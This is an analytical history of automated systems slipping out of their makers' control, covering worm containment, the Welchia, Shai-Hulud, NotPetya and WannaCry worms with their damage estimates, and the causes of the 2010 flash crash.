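Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10 per cent required a reaction within 3 minutes for blacklisting or 18 for filtering. At 1,000 a second, filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer was faster still. At its early growth rate, blacklisting would have had to react in about 12 seconds, and a universal filter to start within about 80 seconds of the first infection to keep infections to 1 per cent.

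Moore, Shannon and colleagues then considered cases where only some networks filter traffic. With a two-hour reaction time against the Code Red-like worm, filters at the borders of three-quarters of customer networks let it reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 per cent. Large providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own, and the ten largest were on nearly 90 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

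Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. Even when the filters came on in less than a second, a worm making 100 infection attempts a second still infected at least 18 per cent of machines within a day, because it could spread through the few unfiltered routes.

People could not react nearly this fast. Writing and testing a patch usually took days, and most machines hit by Code Red stayed vulnerable for 16 days. Moore and colleagues concluded from that outbreak that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. Containment would therefore have to be automatic and start within minutes, and providers would have to cooperate closely.

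An automatic defence also acts before anyone can check its decision, so if it mistakes a healthy machine for an infected one, it cuts that machine off.

### Welchia, a worm meant to help

Someone soon tried to automate repair with another worm. On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows, and it infected more than 100,000 computers within a week. Welchia then appeared, broke in through the same flaw, and tried to remove Blaster and download Microsoft's patch, as Bekker reported in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003).

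There is a reasonable case for a worm that repairs vulnerable machines. Many owners leave their machines unrepaired for weeks, and the worm can reach those machines without waiting for their owners. Each repair also lowers the harmful worm's $K$ by removing a machine from the vulnerable population.

According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), the Welchia worm brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill. The Navy had kept out another worm, Blaster, by updating its antivirus software to recognise it. The software did not recognise Welchia, and by the time an update arrived, thousands of machines were infected.

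The Navy had had Microsoft's patch for a month and was about to install it, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused trouble. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said afterwards that he wished the Navy had installed it two days sooner. Welchia's author may also have wanted the machines patched, but took the decision away from the people responsible for them, who had a sensible reason to wait.

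Welchia also reached the US State Department. A spokeswoman told Internet News that the worm slowed normal communications "to a crawl" (*Welchia Hits State Department Computers*). The department cut off communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned up.

Welchia also arrived after the worst of the Blaster outbreak was over. Blaster's activity had begun to fall within about eight hours of the start, and Welchia added more traffic. It also failed to eliminate Blaster, which thousands of machines were still spreading a year later.

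Weaver (2003), who had worked on the Slammer studies, wrote to the Bugtraq security mailing list that the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. He cited a report that three-quarters of the Navy's network had been unusable. Route Fifty reported 50,000 affected computers on a network of about 97,000 users, which suggests the share was closer to half, but either figure supports his point.

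Welchia's good intentions affected what it did inside a machine but not how much traffic it produced, and its author had no way to see or recall the copies. The Xerox researchers had also meant well, but they needed their stop message to shut their worm down.

### Fewer mass worms after 2005, and a new route

From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Halstead and Righetti write that better security has since made this much harder, and that states have carried out the recent major attacks. In their view, the main obstacle is now the exploit. A fast, destructive worm needs one that works without user action, gives extensive control over the machine, and affects widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two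 large worms of 2017, both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters, who broadly agreed that finding such an exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more. Only about 20 people answered each round, so the factor is a rough judgement. But it fits the epidemic model, in which a worm without a good exploit has a tiny $N$ and hardly spreads, however fast it sends out copies. Most of the improvement came from closing the openings beforehand, so the decline of mass worms doesn't show that people have learned to react in two minutes.

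Worms returned in 2025 by a route that needs no such exploit. Programmers build software largely from packages, pieces of shared code that they download from public registries. In September a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key that let the developer publish packages, it used the key to release new versions of the developer's other packages with itself added. Anyone who installed one of those could pass the worm on in the same way. A second wave followed in November.

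Like the Morris worm, Shai-Hulud spread through trust between computers and their users, so it didn't have to search billions of addresses at random. But it had to wait for a person or an automatic build system to install an infected package. The registry's operator could also withdraw infected versions for everyone, a central control that defenders had lacked against Slammer. But withdrawing a package does not remove copies already installed, and a stolen key keeps working until someone cancels it.

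## NotPetya and damage beyond the intended target

The people who released NotPetya in June 2017 intended to destroy data, whereas Robert Morris and Welchia's author did not intend the damage their worms did. NotPetya's target seems to have been Ukraine, but the worm also disrupted ports, factories and hospitals in other parts of the world. The attackers intended harm but could not determine where it fell. A weapon can therefore work exactly as built and still be partly out of its owners' control, because control includes being able to predict what a system will do.

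### How NotPetya got in and spread

Many companies that pay tax in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, puts its users at about a million businesses, or 80 per cent of those in the country. The attackers broke into the firm that makes the program, reportedly with an employee's stolen password and through a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then hid a back door in M.E.Doc's updates. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction of the attack for the US Department of Energy, an infected update went out on 22 June. Five days later NotPetya began to spread from the computers that had installed the update.

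NotPetya had two main ways of spreading to other computers on the same network. The first was EternalBlue, an exploit that the National Security Agency had kept secret for five years before a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch for newer versions of Windows, but many owners hadn't installed it. The second was to steal passwords and use them to log in to other computers. Windows kept the passwords of logged-in users in memory, where a program with enough privileges could recover them.

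The two methods were much more effective together. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of the attack's economic effects, explains that the worm could infect an unpatched computer, take the passwords it found there, and use them to enter patched computers. In the epidemic model, the vulnerable population $N$ inside a company therefore included both the unpatched machines and, if the worm found an administrator's password, every machine that password opened.

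NotPetya's payload restarted each computer and displayed a false message that Windows was repairing the disk while it encrypted the data. It then showed a ransom note. Ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can sell the key. The attackers behind NotPetya had no key to sell and could not have undone the damage themselves, because they hadn't designed the program to keep track of the keys.

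### The attribution and the intended target

In February 2018 the British and then the American government publicly blamed Russia, as Fortune (2018) reported. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* lists four of them as alleged developers of parts of NotPetya.

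NotPetya's design and the location of its victims suggest that the attackers meant to confine it to Ukraine. They released it through a program for filing Ukrainian taxes. Halstead and Righetti add that it used EternalBlue only within networks, although a small change would have let it spread between them, as WannaCry had done the month before. About three-quarters of reported infections were in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said that a tenth of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that about half of those were beyond repair.

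Steinberg and colleagues think the attackers also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. That would make a multinational with a Ukrainian office an intended victim, but it doesn't account for everyone the worm hit. NotPetya infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned energy companies. It also reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, which lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology computer systems for about a week. Russia cited the infections in Russia as a reason to doubt its responsibility, but a badly aimed Russian attack would explain them just as well.

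The attackers were targeting Ukraine, but they limited the worm's spread by network. This confined it to the country only when all of an organisation's computers were there. In a multinational, the computer that filed Ukrainian tax returns could be on the same network as the head office and every foreign branch, so the worm could cross borders without leaving the company's network.

### The outage at Maersk

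A.P. Møller-Maersk, a Danish shipping company that had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity and managed 76 ports, had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the Ukrainian office's server received the infected update on 22 June, and that an administrator logged in to it on 26 June, which gave NotPetya the administrator's credentials. On 27 June the worm spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes. Within about an hour it had brought down the company's computer systems worldwide.

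Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, according to Steinberg and colleagues. The published times are not exact. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk's systems were down by 6:21 a.m. US Eastern time, but it also cites Microsoft data that put the command to launch NotPetya at about 6:30. Still, even if the worm had taken ten times as long to spread, it would have finished before the staff disconnected the network.

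After the attack, Idaho National Laboratory identified 102 traces it could have left before the worm was triggered, and judged that people had a good chance of noticing about 20 of them. But the laboratory's analysts knew what they were looking for, while Maersk's staff would have had to suspect a routine update to their tax software.

The outage affected physical equipment as well as offices. At 17 terminals, cranes or entry gates stopped working properly, and lorries queued outside while nobody could tell where the containers should go. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system was also down, so after some days employees began taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and keeping records on paper. This worked surprisingly well, and Maersk said it lost only about 20 per cent of its shipping volume.

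Recovery nearly failed because of how Maersk had arranged its backups. The company had copies of most individual servers, but it also needed a domain controller, a server that records which users may use which systems. Maersk had about 150 of these and had programmed them to restore one another. This works if they fail one at a time, but NotPetya simultaneously wiped every controller it could reach, and the company had no separate backup.

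One controller survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected the office from the network before the worm arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain. As many as 600 people at a time worked at the recovery centre there. They reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. Idaho National Laboratory gives the totals as 3,500 servers and 49,000 computers.

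### What the attackers chose and what they left to the worm

The attackers designed the worm to be destructive, released it through M.E.Doc at a time they chose, and restricted it to the networks it entered. After that, they didn't need to choose individual victims. The worm spread wherever the exploit or a stolen password allowed, and how far it could go depended on how the victims had set up their networks.

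Maersk's technology managers had warned about its outdated software, slow patching and lack of segmentation (barriers between parts of a network). Some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign of its network security but never carried it out. Steinberg and colleagues report that the work did not count towards the technology executives' performance pay. With better segmentation, the same worm might have destroyed little outside the Ukrainian office.

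NotPetya also hit the advertising group WPP, but cost it only about $15 million. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the limited damage to WPP's systems not being fully integrated. The comparison with Maersk is imperfect, since an advertising group has no port equipment to shut down, but poor integration, which companies usually regard as a weakness, seems to have protected WPP.

The attackers deliberately used NotPetya to do harm, so their lack of complete control over it doesn't make them any less responsible. They couldn't predict where the damage would end, because they couldn't know how every company that used M.E.Doc had arranged its network, or who had logged in to which server the day before.

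### WannaCry and its kill switch

In May 2017 WannaCry, which used the same exploit to spread across the internet, infected some 230,000 machines in about seven hours. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, then halted most of the damage by registering a web address.

Before encrypting a computer, each copy of WannaCry checked whether a certain gibberish web address led to a live page, and stopped if it did. Nobody owned the address at first, so the worm went ahead. Once Hutchins had registered it for a small fee, new copies found a live page and stopped. Like the Xerox stop message, this reached copies all over the network without anyone having to find them, but this time it was a stranger who stopped the worm.

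The kill switch did not work everywhere. A copy behind a firewall that blocked the address could not reach the page, so it kept encrypting. Some internet providers may also have blocked the address for a time because it was associated with the worm, which would have disabled the kill switch for their customers.

Halstead and Righetti call WannaCry's kill switch accidental, but also say it is unclear why the worm's developers included it. Hutchins has said the code shows signs that it escaped slightly before the developers were ready, so the check may have been unfinished work. They may also have wanted some control over the spread. In either case, they left the address unregistered, so anyone who read the code could register it and trigger the switch. Defenders could not have relied on such a mistake, and a similar switch would hardly have helped Maersk, where NotPetya did its damage within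 about an hour.

### Where the figure of 10 billion dollars comes from

Companies' own reports are the firmest evidence of what NotPetya cost. Crosignani and colleagues collected losses from stock-exchange filings and the press for eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia:

| Company | Reported loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million in 2017 | Disruption to drug manufacturing, research and sales; unfilled vaccine orders |
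| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue and repairs at its European subsidiary, TNT Express |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue and the rebuilding of its computer systems |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Disrupted food distribution; $84 million went on investigating and restoring networks |
| The other four | $267 million | Lost or delayed sales and repairs |

These add up to about $1.8 billion. Other figures for the same companies are somewhat higher. Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million for Merck, and Maersk's former technology chief later put its loss at $350 million. The US indictment alleges that Heritage Valley, TNT Express and an unnamed American drug manufacturer together lost nearly $1 billion.

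The damage from NotPetya is usually put at 10 billion dollars. Idaho National Laboratory repeats this figure as an estimate, and Steinberg and colleagues call it a White House assessment. Halstead and Righetti traced it to a claim by Tom Bossert, who was the Trump administration's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack. They found no public calculation behind it. Bossert may have seen evidence that others haven't, but nobody outside the government can check his figure.

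Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimated the damage and explained its method. In it, Crosignani and colleagues examined how much the attack cost companies that did business with the eight victims. They used a database of commercial relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the victims, then compared each with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no commercial relationship with the victims. For example, a manufacturer that shipped with Maersk might be compared with a similar one that used another shipping line.

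Their model, for data from 2014 to 2018, is

$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha + \beta\,(Post_t \times Affected_i) + \xi_i + \eta_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the profit of company $i$, before interest and tax, divided by its assets in year $t$. $Post_t$ is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 before, and $Affected_i$ is 1 for a company linked to a victim. $\xi_i$ accounts for lasting differences between companies, $\eta_{jt}$ accounts for anything that affected the whole peer group $j$ that year, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, is the change in affected companies' profitability beyond the change among their peers.

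For customers, $\beta$ was −0.013, a loss of 1.3 cents of annual profit per dollar of assets, or about a quarter of the typical company's profit. The standard error was 0.006, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 2.5 cents. The losses were concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, while those with five or more showed no fall in profit, as one would expect if the attack did harm by interrupting deliveries. Suppliers showed no significant loss, and neither did the customers' own customers.

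Crosignani and colleagues used this result to estimate a "conservative" loss of $7.3 billion for the customers, four times the victims' own losses. But the calculation seems to contain a mistake. The $7.3 billion is 1.3 per cent of the customers' combined annual profits, which were about $558 billion on the published averages, whereas the result was a fall in profits equal to 1.3 per cent of assets. The customers had assets of about $9.1 trillion, so the correct multiplication gives about $118 billion a year. That is not credible either, because $\beta$ is an average that counts small and large companies equally, while the very largest hold most of the assets. The study is good evidence that the harm spread to customers, but it doesn't establish how many dollars they lost. The peer-reviewed version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), still reports the fourfold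 amplification.

Halstead and Righetti accept the $7.3 billion figure but raise other problems. It may overstate the total damage because one company's lost sales may be a competitor's gain, which would also widen the gap between affected customers and the companies they were compared with. Some sales were only delayed. The figure may also be too low, because the study leaves out governments, unlisted companies and all of Ukraine. A rough adjustment to include Ukraine, allowing for lower incomes there, raises the total to $17 billion.

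Halstead and Righetti's second method started from a statement by Ukraine's finance minister that the attack had cost 0.5 per cent of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. They divided this by an estimated 500,000 Ukrainian infections and scaled the cost per infection by income in other countries, which gave a world total of $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time.

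Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at $3 billion to $10 billion and lean towards the top of that range, mainly because of the customers' losses. Without the $7.3 billion, there is much less reason to favour the top. The figures from the eight companies and the minister add up to about $2.4 billion, and the real total must be higher because many victims published nothing. Several billion dollars is a reasonable estimate. The total could be as high as $10 billion, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it.

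The estimates for WannaCry are weaker still. Halstead and Righetti put its damage at $1 billion to $4 billion. They got the lower figure by scaling up a study that found £6 million in costs to English hospitals. For the upper figure, they assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which is probably too high because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. The upper figure also depends on the doubtful NotPetya total and on an anonymous expert's estimate of Ukrainian infections, which he extrapolated from the companies where he had helped with the clean-up.

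## How trading programs produced the 2010 flash crash

Many programs trading with one another caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010, whereas investigators can trace the damage from a worm attack to a single program. Most of the trading programs seem to have done what their owners wanted. Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. Eastern time, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent. They recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes, and no news explained either the fall or the recovery.

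### Order books, futures and arbitrage

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each thing it trades, a list of traders' standing offers to buy and to sell. Suppose the best offers to buy a company's shares are for 100 at $10.00, 200 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95. Someone who wants to sell 500 immediately gets $10.00 for each of the first 100, $9.99 for each of the next 200 and $9.95 for each of the rest. The price has dropped by 5 cents, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. With fewer offers to buy in the book, the same order would push the price down further.

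A *market maker* posts offers to both buy and sell, and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. It tries to resell quickly whatever it buys, because it loses money if the price falls first. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, do much of the market making in modern markets. In the market where the flash crash began, no rule required anyone to act as a market maker.

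Traders in that market buy and sell an *index future*, a contract whose value depends on the level of a share index on a set date. The contract, called the E-mini, is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, which make money for the seller when the index drops.

*Arbitrage* means buying something in one market while selling the same thing, or something very similar, at a higher price in another. When the E-mini becomes cheap relative to shares, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell the shares themselves or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. These trades bring the prices back together, so they also spread a fall in the E-mini to the stock market.

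A *stop-loss order* is an instruction to a broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Investors use it to limit their losses, but it adds a sale when prices are already falling, and that sale can trigger someone else's stop-loss order.

### An order to sell without regard to price

The standard account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staffs of the American regulators for futures and shares. Markets were already unsettled before the crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton, in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), blamed this on worsening economic news from Europe and described sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

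At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The report did not name the investor, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies it as Waddell & Reed, an American mutual fund company. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

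A volume target makes the algorithm sell slowly when few people are trading and faster when many are, because a busy market may absorb a sale that would overwhelm a quiet one. Over the previous three days, the market had traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

The sell program finished in about 20 minutes, according to the CFTC and SEC staff. Within the previous year, the same investor had made a sale of similar or larger size using both manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. That time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

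### The fall in the E-mini

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers of the contracts. Other buyers included investors who wanted to keep them and arbitrageurs, who sold shares or SPY at the same time. After several minutes, the high-frequency traders began selling the contracts they had accumulated, competing with the algorithm for the remaining buyers.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute. If it was keeping to its 9 per cent target, the market was trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, five times the average of the previous days.

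Much of this trading did not reduce the number of contracts that needed a lasting buyer. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) reports that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent, from 1,127.75 at 2:32 to 1,070 by 2:45:27. Within about another second it was at 1,056. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At its average rate, the sell algorithm alone could have used them up in 24 seconds.

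The exchange had an automatic safeguard that stopped all trades in the E-mini for five seconds if the next trade would move its price by more than 6 points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. At 2:45:28, the next trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points, so the pause began. Trading resumed at a price of 1,056.75, and within seconds the price started to climb. By 3:06 it was at 1,123.75, almost back where it had been when the sale began.

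The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, according to the CFTC and SEC staff, even though prices were rising fast. It sold more contracts in the six minutes after the pause than in the 13 minutes before it. Evidently, a sale of that size did not have to lower the price if there were enough buyers. Buyers who held on to their contracts bought more than 110,000 in the 23 minutes after the pause, compared with about 50,000 during the fall.

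### How volume fed back into selling

The 9 per cent rule uses volume as a measure of demand, but volume only measures how often contracts change hands. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then resell the same contracts to one another until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived. If buyers who intend to hold the contracts still take only 900 a minute, the other 1,800 accumulate with traders who don't want to keep them.

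A simple model shows how this can build on itself. Let $V_t$ be the volume in minute $t$, and let $F$ be the volume that the market would have without the algorithm. The algorithm sells $0.09\,V_{t-1}$ contracts in that minute. If each of these changes hands $m$ times, counting the algorithm's own sale, then

$$V_t = F + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

As long as $0.09\,m$ is below one, the volume settles at

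$$V = \frac{F}{1-0.09\,m}$$

If every contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, $m$ is 1 and the algorithm raises the volume by only a tenth. If each contract changes hands about 7.4 times, the volume triples. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the volume never settles, and the algorithm sells more every minute until it runs out of contracts or something else stops it.

Nobody has published a measurement of $m$. The loop explains how the sale could speed up as buyers became scarcer, but other selling also contributed to the volume that day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net during the fall, over twice as many as the algorithm had sold by then.

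Each half of the loop looks harmless on its own. Selling a fixed share of the volume is an ordinary way to handle a large order, and high-frequency traders resell to each other every day. A programmer who checked either program separately could find that it worked correctly.

### Sixteen accounts that behaved normally

Kirilenko and colleagues used unusually detailed records, which the exchange gives the CFTC and which identify the account on each side of every transaction. They examined more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. *The Flash Crash*, the version Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues published in 2017, classified an account as an intermediary if it traded at least 10 contracts in a day and kept its holdings small both during the day and at its end. It called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.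 These labels were based only on the three earlier days, so unusual behavior during the crash could not change an account's group.

The combined net holdings of all these intermediaries did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The sell program was more than twelve times as large. At the 1,800 surplus contracts a minute in the illustration above, the intermediaries would have reached that maximum in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. After that, they could have bought more contracts only by selling others.

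During the 13 minutes of the fall, investors who were reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were increasing theirs bought, which is close to the 35,000 that the algorithm sold in the same period. Without the algorithm's sales, the two sides would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded the same way, but other traders would probably have acted differently in a calmer market. Traders outside the intermediary groups bought most of the excess, many of them probably as part of arbitrage with the stock market.

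To find out whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues modelled how their holdings moved from one second to the next:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \varphi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \delta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{20}\beta_i\,\frac{\Delta p_{t-i}}{0.25} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the group's net holding, $\Delta y_t$ is its change in that second, and $\Delta p_{t-i}$ is the change in price $i$ seconds earlier. Dividing by 0.25 expresses the price change in the smallest steps the market allows. The coefficient $\delta$ measures how quickly the group gets rid of what it holds, and the $\beta_i$ measure its response to current and past price changes. The other terms are a constant $\alpha$, the effect $\varphi$ of the previous second's trading, and an unexplained remainder $\varepsilon_t$.

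They then tested whether these coefficients changed during the crash. For the high-frequency traders, only one differed significantly while prices were falling, which is about what chance would produce with more than 20 coefficients to test. The same test found a change for the Market Makers over the same 13 minutes, so the small amount of data may not explain why it found so little for the high-frequency traders. Several of the high-frequency traders' coefficients differed during the recovery, although a joint test gave little evidence of an overall change.

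The 2011 version concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but "exacerbated market volatility". The 2017 abstract omits that judgement and says only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. But the 2017 paper still reports that these traders rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, and that prices fell significantly further as they sold.

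On three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34 per cent of the sales that executed immediately against the best buy offer. Their share was 55 per cent for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped. So they regularly sold just ahead of a fall, often by accepting buy offers that slower traders had not yet withdrawn. On a normal day this moves the price only a small step, because other buyers are waiting just below. On 6 May there were hardly any such buyers, so the same selling helped push the price down much further.

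According to the 2011 version, intermediaries with such small holdings could not have caused or prevented the fall without trading very differently. A cascade can therefore develop even when none of its main programs does anything unusual. Someone watching each program for abnormal behaviour might have seen nothing wrong with the 16 busiest accounts in the market.

The evidence on whether the programs could learn is less complete. The sell algorithm's rule is public and involves no learning. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of the other algorithms trading that day, and some of these may have adjusted themselves using past data. But the high-frequency traders' stable pattern suggests that their programs did not adapt while prices were falling.

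### Shares that sold for a cent

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 transactions in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50. At one moment Apple's shares traded at almost $100,000 each.

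These prices came from *stub quotes*, which are offers to buy or sell at prices so far from the market that nobody would normally accept them, such as a bid of one cent. Market makers in shares often had to show a buying and a selling price at all times, and those who did not want to trade used stub quotes to meet the obligation. When other buyers withdrew, the stub quotes were the best bids left. A stop-loss order to sell at any available price could then execute against one.

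Buyers had withdrawn partly because firms' safeguards worked. The CFTC and SEC staff found that many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too fast, so that people could check the data and decide whether it was safe to continue. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but every system that stopped took its offers out of the market. A firm that switches off its buying program in a falling market makes the fall worse for everyone still trading, whereas an administrator who switched off a computer during the Morris worm removed one source of infection.

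The exchanges undid some of the harm by cancelling trades at least 60 per cent away from the earlier prices, but a person who had sold at half price could not get the sale cancelled this way. Regulators had not yet introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading after a large price move.

### Competing explanations

Explaining the crash took far longer than the crash itself, as Wiener had warned could happen with fast machines. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings released on 18 May and the main report released on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Researchers still disagree about parts of the explanation.

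Accounts differ on how the algorithm placed its orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would put much less pressure on the price than selling to existing bidders. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself, found that about half the orders were to sell immediately at the best available price. Their evidence is more direct, and it supports the staff's view that the sale could have pushed the price down.

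Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, give more weight to a breakdown of arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in Chicago to buyers in New York by buying the futures in Chicago and selling shares or SPY in New York. If they stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this breakdown suggestive. They estimate that arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, but the steep part of the fall had begun at about 2:42. The breakdown therefore better explains why the fall continued than why it started.

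To check whether the markets had lost contact, Aldrich and colleagues matched price changes in the E-mini with changes in the SPY order book on Nasdaq, to the millisecond. Until the pause, Nasdaq orders followed Chicago's price changes after the usual 7 or 8 milliseconds. After the pause, the connection disappeared until about 2:55. For roughly three of those minutes, SPY was more expensive than the E-mini, and the gap at its widest was at least five index points, or $250 per contract.

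Arbitrageurs would ordinarily compete for such a profit within moments. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that the arbitrageurs had reached limits on how much they could hold. The clearing firms that guarantee their trades set these limits in advance. In a normal market, prices move both ways and an arbitrageur can soon unwind a position. On 6 May, arbitrageurs who kept buying futures and selling shares would have built up large positions in both markets with no chance to reduce them. If the conjecture is right, the limits were another sensible precaution that made the market more fragile.

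Delays in trade reports also raise doubt about whether the five-second pause ended the crash. The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange paused trading, and both the CFTC and SEC staff and Kirilenko and colleagues connect the two. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later, starting at about the same time as the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and prices recovered soon afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, and returned when they could tell which prices were old. The late reports may equally have been a result of the frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that the pause was also necessary.

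Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara studied trading before the crash using VPIN, a measure that divides trading into blocks of equal volume and calculates the imbalance between buying and selling in each. Large imbalances worry market makers because the people trading with them may know something they don't. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the study found abnormal levels of this "order-flow toxicity" in the hours leading up to the crash. This would help explain why so few buyers remained by mid-afternoon, but a condition that lasted for hours cannot explain why the fall began at a particular minute.

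### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A large number of false sell orders can make other traders expect the price to fall and sell. Sarao's program allegedly placed orders to sell 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best selling prices, 2,400 in all, and kept them just far enough above the market price to avoid a sale.

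Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders could move the price. For 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared the excess of sell orders over buy orders in one five-second period with the price change in the next. An extra 2,400 contracts at those four price levels lowered the price by an estimated 0.0135 basis points at most (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). In the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 6 May.

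An average over 34 days is weak evidence about the day of the crash, because a little selling pressure may matter much more when hardly any buyers are left. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a contribution from Sarao, and that some algorithms may have been monitoring imbalances deep in the order book. But they found similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, and no crash followed. They conclude that his orders probably did not cause the crash and that he could not have foreseen it, even if his spoofing was illegal.

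Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. The plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but a person can manipulate prices for profit without causing a crash. If the government's stronger claim were true, one trader working from London could bring down a market where contracts worth more than $100 billion traded each day.

Aldrich and colleagues instead support the staff's explanation, in which a large and badly designed sale hit a market that was already short of buyers. They also built a simulation in which a crash becomes more likely as the share of fast traders who accept existing offers grows. The simulation shows that the explanation could work, though they acknowledge that other models might fit as well. Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". Which explanation is right matters less for the question of control than for assigning blame, because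 in each of them programs following their ordinary rules amplified the first disturbance.

### Crashes before and after 2010

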